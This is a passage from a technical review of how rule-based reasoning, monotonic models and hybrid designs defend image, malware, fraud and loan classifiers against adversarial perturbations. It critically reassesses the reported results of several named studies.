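For PDF malware, the multi-task network achieves, without rules, almost all of the rise from 22.6% to 54.5% that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. CARE leads that network by 0.7 points, or about four of the 615 test files. On road signs, CARE leads the best baseline by about five of 486 images.

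The gains on AwA2 and Word50 are too large to be chance. At the highest noise level on AwA2, CARE leads the best baseline by about 25 points at a radius of zero and about 26 points at a radius of 2.0. Most of the benefit therefore comes from classifying noisy images more accurately, which also improves the certified results. An L2 radius of 2.0 is also small for images of this size, since it guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 1.3/255.

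Adding detectors raised CARE's certified accuracy considerably. On AwA2, at the highest noise level and a radius of 2.0, it was 29.2% with 10 detectors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them, using an ordinary noise-trained main network. The best baseline reached 36.0%, so 10 detectors were not enough to beat it. An ensemble of networks that all predict the species gained little from extra members, rising from 46.4% with 3 networks to 48.2% with 30 at the middle noise level and a radius of 1.0.

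These results support using detectors for different properties, but they don't establish that the rules are responsible. AwA2 assigns attributes to whole species, so each detector learns to separate one group of species from the rest. Together, the detectors' outputs form a long code for each species, much like the arbitrary codes suggested earlier as a control. Random groupings of species might work nearly as well, but CARE's experiments don't test this.

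Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph network with a linear classifier that receives the same detector outputs. It reached at most 36.4% accuracy at a radius of 2.0, and they conclude that the reasoning step is necessary. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, at the lowest noise level, the linear classifier had 79.8% accuracy at a radius of zero, compared with 84.0% for the main network alone. It could have matched the main network by ignoring the other detectors, so it was probably trained poorly. Second, the published figures for one version of the linear classifier are identical to those for the multi-task network, a different model, at every radius and noise level, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

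CARE also takes a lot of computation. If the main task and each of the 113 detectors used a separate ResNet-50, certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies would take more than a million network evaluations.

*COLEP* (2024) extends certified reasoning to conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. For an unclear sign, the set might be "speed limit 20" and "speed limit 120". The designer calibrates the method on held-out data so that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. COLEP applies the rules with probabilistic circuits and computes bounds on each label's probability under any perturbation up to a given size. It uses these bounds to construct a certified prediction set. Coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the true label, has to be judged together with the size of the sets, because a set of all 12 signs always contains the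 right one.

### Rejecting inputs that break the rules

A system can also refuse to answer when its detectors conflict, as in Melacci and colleagues' rule check. When the main network outputs "stop" and the octagon detector finds no octagon, KEMLP has to favor one of them, and its answer is wrong whenever the attacker has fooled the one with more weight. Rejection avoids that choice, but a person or another system must then handle the image.

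The rarer attacks are, the more clean images a check rejects for each attack it could catch. If a check rejects about 10% of clean images, as theirs does, and one image in 1,000 is an attack, the system rejects about 100 clean images for every attack it could catch. That may be acceptable for files that a person will review, but not for a car that has to respond to each sign.

An attacker who knows the rules can evade the check by choosing wrong labels that satisfy them, but this takes a larger perturbation. Rejecting inputs whose labels break the rules can therefore still help when the attacker is limited to small perturbations. It is likely to help less when a single network computes all the labels from shared features, because the attacker can then shift related labels together.

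Rules of the form "every cat is an animal" also fail if an attacker lowers the scores of all the labels to near zero, because no implication is broken and the system accepts an image in which it has recognised nothing. Requiring at least one class to apply prevents this, but the attacker can still make the system assign the image to a different class whose labels are consistent.

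## Using rules to protect tabular classifiers

Rules have an advantage on tabular data that they lack on images, because they take their inputs directly from named columns instead of from an attribute network that an attacker could fool. Many are also exact, such as the formula for loan instalments. Designers have used rules to reject impossible records, choose training examples, restrict the shape of the classifier, and classify records in place of the network.

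### Rejecting impossible records

The simplest defence is a validity check in front of the classifier. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a monitoring system that quarantines any record that violates a constraint. Such a check cannot stop attacks that respect the constraints. In the phishing test by Ben-Tov and colleagues, a check against the mined constraints would have rejected about four in five of TabPGD's records before the projection step, but only about one in nine after it.

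The check still limits what an attacker can do. In the loan example, the raw FGSM step lowered the risk score by 0.85, while the feasible attack that succeeded lowered it by 0.149. A lender can impose part of this limit without rejecting anyone by computing the instalment itself instead of accepting a submitted figure. Simonetto and colleagues note that many columns in credit scoring already come from internal processing that the applicant cannot access.

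Rules mined from data may reject genuine records, which exact rules never do. The constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from their bank data would reject more than a tenth of genuine customers' records and still accept a quarter of the broken ones. Some datasets have no usable rules. One of the four datasets in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues contains credit card transactions, and its publishers replaced most columns with anonymous combinations of the originals. No rule about the original columns could be applied, so filtering out infeasible records had no effect.

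Clipping unusual values, another defence, seems to work worse. It failed on Lending Club and lowered the neural network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.412 to 0.367 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.326 on Sparkov. Fraudulent records often contain extreme values, so clipping may remove some of the evidence that helps the network detect fraud.

### Adversarial training on feasible records

Adversarial training on tables should use perturbations that could occur. In the loan example, FGSM lowers the loan amount and raises the instalment, a combination that violates the formula. The feasible attack that succeeds raises both. A network trained only on the FGSM records would learn to resist an impossible change without being trained on the feasible attack.

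Some of the clearest evidence comes from Windows malware. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) uses eight black-box attacks that alter a program file without changing what the program does, so every adversarial record is feasible. It measures robustness as the share of 200 correctly detected malware samples that withstood all eight attacks. Training on 1,033 adversarial examples raised this share to about 95%, from 81% for a random forest and 75% for gradient-boosted trees, with no loss of AUC. However, each attack ran for at most 60 seconds, and the training examples appear to come from the same kinds of attack as the test, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to new transformations.

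Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural architectures designed for tabular data against the constrained attack CAA on five datasets. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, on three of the datasets after standard and adversarial training.

| Architecture | Credit: standard | Credit: adversarial | Phishing: standard | Phishing: adversarial | Intensive care: standard | Intensive care: adversarial |
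|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 8.9 | 56.7 | 45.9 | 65.1 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 10.8 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 49.5 | 69.8 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 58.0 | 90.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 91.8 | 5.3 | 58.4 |

In the paper's own figures, adversarial training improved 18 of the 25 combinations of architecture and dataset, many by a large margin, while two stayed the same and five got worse. This contradicts the paper's statement that every case improved. In the worst case, STG on credit data, clean accuracy also fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, so the training itself probably failed.

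The accuracy figures probably cover only the class that the attacker wants to flip, such as loans that the lender should refuse. After adversarial training, TabNet has a clean accuracy of 0.0% on the credit data, where 80% of records belong to one class and 20% to the other. If the figures covered both classes, a model that always gave the same answer would still score 20% or 80%. If they cover only the targeted class, a model that refuses every loan would score 100%. TabNet's clean accuracy on the intensive care data rose from 79.8% to 98.4% with adversarial training, so part of its gain in robustness may come from predicting the targeted class more often. Error rates on the other class would show whether it does.

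On a fifth dataset, which covers malware and has 24,222 columns, all the models kept at least 93% robust accuracy without any defence. The constraints may allow an attacker few useful changes, or CAA may work poorly with so many columns. The second explanation should be tested, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that an earlier claim of this kind was mostly due to weak attacks.

Synthetic training records can also help. Simonetto and colleagues combined adversarial training with six ways of generating extra records. The simplest, Cutmix, mixes half the columns of one record with half the columns of another from the same class. It gave the best result in 7 of 20 combinations of architecture and dataset. Under standard training, they found that robustness to unconstrained attacks did not predict robustness to constrained ones. A designer who tests without the constraints may therefore choose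 the wrong defence.

In the later benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found smaller gains on two datasets than the gain on Lending Club. Under the protocol with repair and mask, adversarial training raised the network's PR-AUC from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. It did not help on the credit card data. Zeng and colleagues generated the training examples with CAPGD and do not state that the examples were feasible. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of feasible examples from that of adversarial training in general. A tester could measure the benefit of feasible examples by training the same network with and without the constraints and running the same constrained attack on both versions.

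### Monotonic classifiers

Spammers have long evaded filters by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. The same method works against malware detectors. Suppose a detector adds 3 to an app's risk score if the app sends text messages, subtracts 1 for each well-known harmless library, and flags any app that scores 2 or more. An attacker who adds four harmless libraries lowers the score from 3 to −1, and the app still sends the messages.

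A monotonic detector prevents this, because its score never falls when a column rises. Let f be the score, τ the threshold, x the record of a detected program and x′ its record after the attack. If the attacker can only raise columns, the proof takes two lines:

1. Since x ≤ x′ in every column, f(x) ≤ f(x′).
2. Since f(x) ≥ τ, it follows that f(x′) ≥ τ, and the detector still flags the program.

The proof doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so it covers any number of additions. This suits malware, where an attacker can make large changes to the file with little downside as long as the program still works. A designer can make an ordinary ReLU network monotonic by requiring every weight to be non-negative, though the constant terms can still be negative. In the example, the weight for harmless libraries would change from −1 to 0.

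The disadvantage is that harmless content can no longer lower a program's score. A genuine messaging app with four well-known libraries now scores 3, the same as the malware. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that an early monotonic malware detector by Incer and colleagues (2018) had a detection rate about 13% lower as a result.

Gimenez and colleagues measured the trade-off between AUC and robustness with two sets of features. The first contains 40 features, such as the number of sections in a file, that they chose because an attacker without the source code can't easily reduce them. The second is EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features. The table shows both measures, in percent, without adversarial training.

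| Model | AUC: 40 features | AUC: EMBER | Robustness: 40 features | Robustness: EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 91.6 | 100 | 82.0 |
| Monotonic network | 69.0 | 87.4 | 100 | 71.5 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 75.0 |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 92.7 | 100 | 73.5 |
| Random forest | 94.6 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 81.0 |

With the 40 features, monotonicity lowered AUC by 21 points for the network and 16 for the boosted trees. The ordinary network also withstood every attack, so in this test the choice of features mattered more than monotonicity. Only the monotonic models have a proof of robustness, but Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise.

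On EMBER, the monotonic models were less robust than the ordinary ones. The first step of the proof does not hold for EMBER, because an attacker can lower some features by adding content. For example, EMBER records each byte value's share of the file. If 20 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, appending 100 bytes with other values lowers that share from 20% to 10%.

Better features can make a classifier more robust. Suppose an attacker replaces calls to one Windows function, CreateFile, with calls to an equivalent one, CreateFileEx. One count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT, proposed by Gimenez and colleagues, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotonic network. It reached 93.0% AUC and 96.0% robustness on EMBER. Its robustness guarantee covers only transformations whose effects on the features appear in the training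 examples. Gimenez and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did at least as well. They dropped every feature that fell in any of the example attacks and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. It reached 95.2% AUC, and no attack succeeded.

Herzog and colleagues try to avoid the loss of accuracy for Android apps. Their detector, MalSets, uses a text encoder to turn each string extracted from an app, such as the name of a permission, into a list of numbers. A small network converts each list into values for a set of channels. For each channel, the detector keeps only the highest value among all the app's strings, and the final layer adds up the channels with non-negative weights. If a permission to send messages gives one channel a value of 0.9 and an added library gives it 0.2, the channel stays at 0.9. Adding a code fragment o to an app S changes the score by

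Σ wⱼ · max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S))

where wⱼ is the weight of channel j and rⱼ its value. No term can be negative, so the score cannot fall.

The text encoder also handles strings that did not occur in training, which detectors with a fixed list of features ignore. In this dataset, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never appeared in the training year. Herzog and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy when there is no attacker. They also report that none of five attacks, which could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps, evaded MalSets. The proof already guarantees the second result for attacks that only add content, so the accuracy is the more informative finding. Their threat model excludes attackers who remove or disguise code.

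*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) compared detectors on 3,461 malicious PDF files. Monotonic classifiers had higher certified accuracy against insertions, but networks trained to withstand both insertions and deletions were more robust against unrestricted attackers.

Monotonicity is harder to use in lending, where applicants can often raise or lower the value in a column. The linear score in the loan example is already monotonic in each column, but the attack still succeeded because the applicant could report a higher income. To protect against this, a lender would have to verify income or leave it out of the score.

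### Thresholds in trees and rule lists

A classifier made entirely of rules can still be easy to fool, because a small change may move a value across a threshold. Suppose a decision tree with a single split approves a loan if annual income is at least 42,000 and refuses it otherwise. An applicant with an income of 41,900 only has to report 100 more to be approved, and an attacker who can see the rule can work this out without gradients or queries. On a column with a range of 100,000, adding 100 is a change of 0.001, a fiftieth of the L∞ budget of 0.05 used earlier. The full budget is enough to get any refused applicant with an income of 37,000 or more approved.

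A short rule list lets a tester compute the exact distance from a record to an error without running an attack. For each rule or leaf that gives a different answer, the tester finds the smallest change to the record that satisfies its conditions, taking account of any earlier rules. The smallest of these changes is the distance to an error. This calculation is much harder for a model that combines hundreds of trees, because a record's score depends on the combination of leaves it reaches. Ten trees with eight leaves each already have about a billion combinations, although many are impossible because their conditions conflict.

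Attacks on tree ensembles often succeed. The table shows the PR-AUC of XGBoost under two black-box attacks tested by Zeng and colleagues. The second column gives the share of positive records, which is roughly the PR-AUC of a random ranking.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.002 | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| Lending Club | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.185 |
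| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.109 | not reported |

On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, both attacks left XGBoost ranking records little better than chance or slightly worse than chance. On the credit card data, the two attacks gave completely different results. Square Attack may have been too weak, or HopSkipJump, which normally minimises the size of the change instead of keeping it within a fixed budget, may have changed the records more than Square Attack did. The HopSkipJump results on Lending Club and IEEE-CIS come from only one or two runs.

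These attacks had no built-in constraints, so many of the perturbed records were impossible. But tree ensembles also fail against feasible attacks. In the intrusion-detection test by Silva and colleagues, valid records generated by A2PM changed most of a boosted tree model's predictions. Working malware files from Gimenez and colleagues evaded boosted trees trained on EMBER features in 25% of cases and a random forest trained on the same features in 19%.

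### Combining a network with rules

Some hybrids use rules only when another model is uncertain. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, learned rules with exceptions from five medical datasets. Their system accepts a conventional model's answer if that model's confidence is above 0.6 and otherwise uses the rules. They tried four types of model on each dataset, using unperturbed records. Accuracy rose significantly in six of the 20 comparisons and fell significantly in two. In four of the six gains, the rules alone did at least as well as the hybrid. For example, the hybrid raised a neural network's accuracy on protein data from 92.50% to 94.71%, but the rules alone reached 95.15%.

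This design gives an attacker two ways to succeed. Suppose a network gives a fraudulent payment of 6,000 a fraud probability of 0.55. The system then applies its rules, one of which flags payments above 5,000. The attacker can alter other columns until the network classifies the payment as legitimate with a confidence of 0.61, so that the system never applies the rule. Or the attacker can lower the payment to 5,000 and keep the network's confidence low, provided that no other rule flags the payment.

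A different combination, which flags a payment whenever either the network or the rule does, would be safer against evasion because the attacker would have to get past both. Any record that evades this system would also have evaded the network alone, so adding the rule can't make evasion easier. The rule also limits each undetected fraudulent payment to 5,000. However, every false alarm from the rule becomes a false alarm of the system.

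Other hybrids inject knowledge into the network before or during training. In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Knowledge Injection Techniques*, Rafanelli, Magnini and colleagues tested three such methods on three tabular datasets. KILL adds a penalty to the loss, KINS extends an ordinary network with modules that imitate the rules, and KBANN builds the whole network from the rules. The researchers degraded the training data at random and compared each network with an ordinary one, repeating every experiment 30 times.

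| Random change to the training data | Cases in which injected knowledge improved robustness |
|---|---|
| Removing records | 6 of 9 |
| Adding noise to the columns | 3 of 9 |
| Changing labels | 4 of 9 |

Most of the differences were small, and none was statistically significant when noise was added. The main exception was KBANN on gene sequences. With 90% of the labels changed, it kept nearly 70% accuracy, while the other networks fell to about 20%, because its rules still contained correct information about the classes. This is evidence about faulty training data, not about attacks that perturb a record after training to exploit a weakness in the finished model.

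The evidence on hybrid intrusion detection has a similar gap. Bizzarri, Jalaian and colleagues, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Network Intrusion Detection System*, added a logic term to the loss of a network that classifies internet traffic. The term penalises the network for labelling harmless traffic as an attack or an attack as harmless. On six types of attack that were absent from the training data, the hybrid recognised 60.47% of records as attacks, compared with 48.34% for the same network without the logic term. Both networks separated harmless traffic from known attacks with over 99% accuracy, so the hybrid did not achieve this by flagging everything.

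The logic term contains no facts about network traffic beyond the labels, so an ordinary extra loss for "harmless or attack" might have the same effect. Two of the six attack types make up 79% of the unseen records, so the gain may not extend to all six. The inputs were 1,500 raw bytes per packet, not named columns, so the hybrid did not benefit from the exact rules that tables allow. Above all, the test measures performance on new kinds of attack traffic, not on traffic optimised against this network.

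None of these three studies reports an adversarial test of its hybrid, so their results don't show whether a tabular hybrid withstands perturbations chosen to fool it. MOEVA would suit such a test when the hybrid returns probabilities. The tester should run MOEVA on the complete hybrid, on the network alone and on the rules alone, with the same limits on what the attacker may change.
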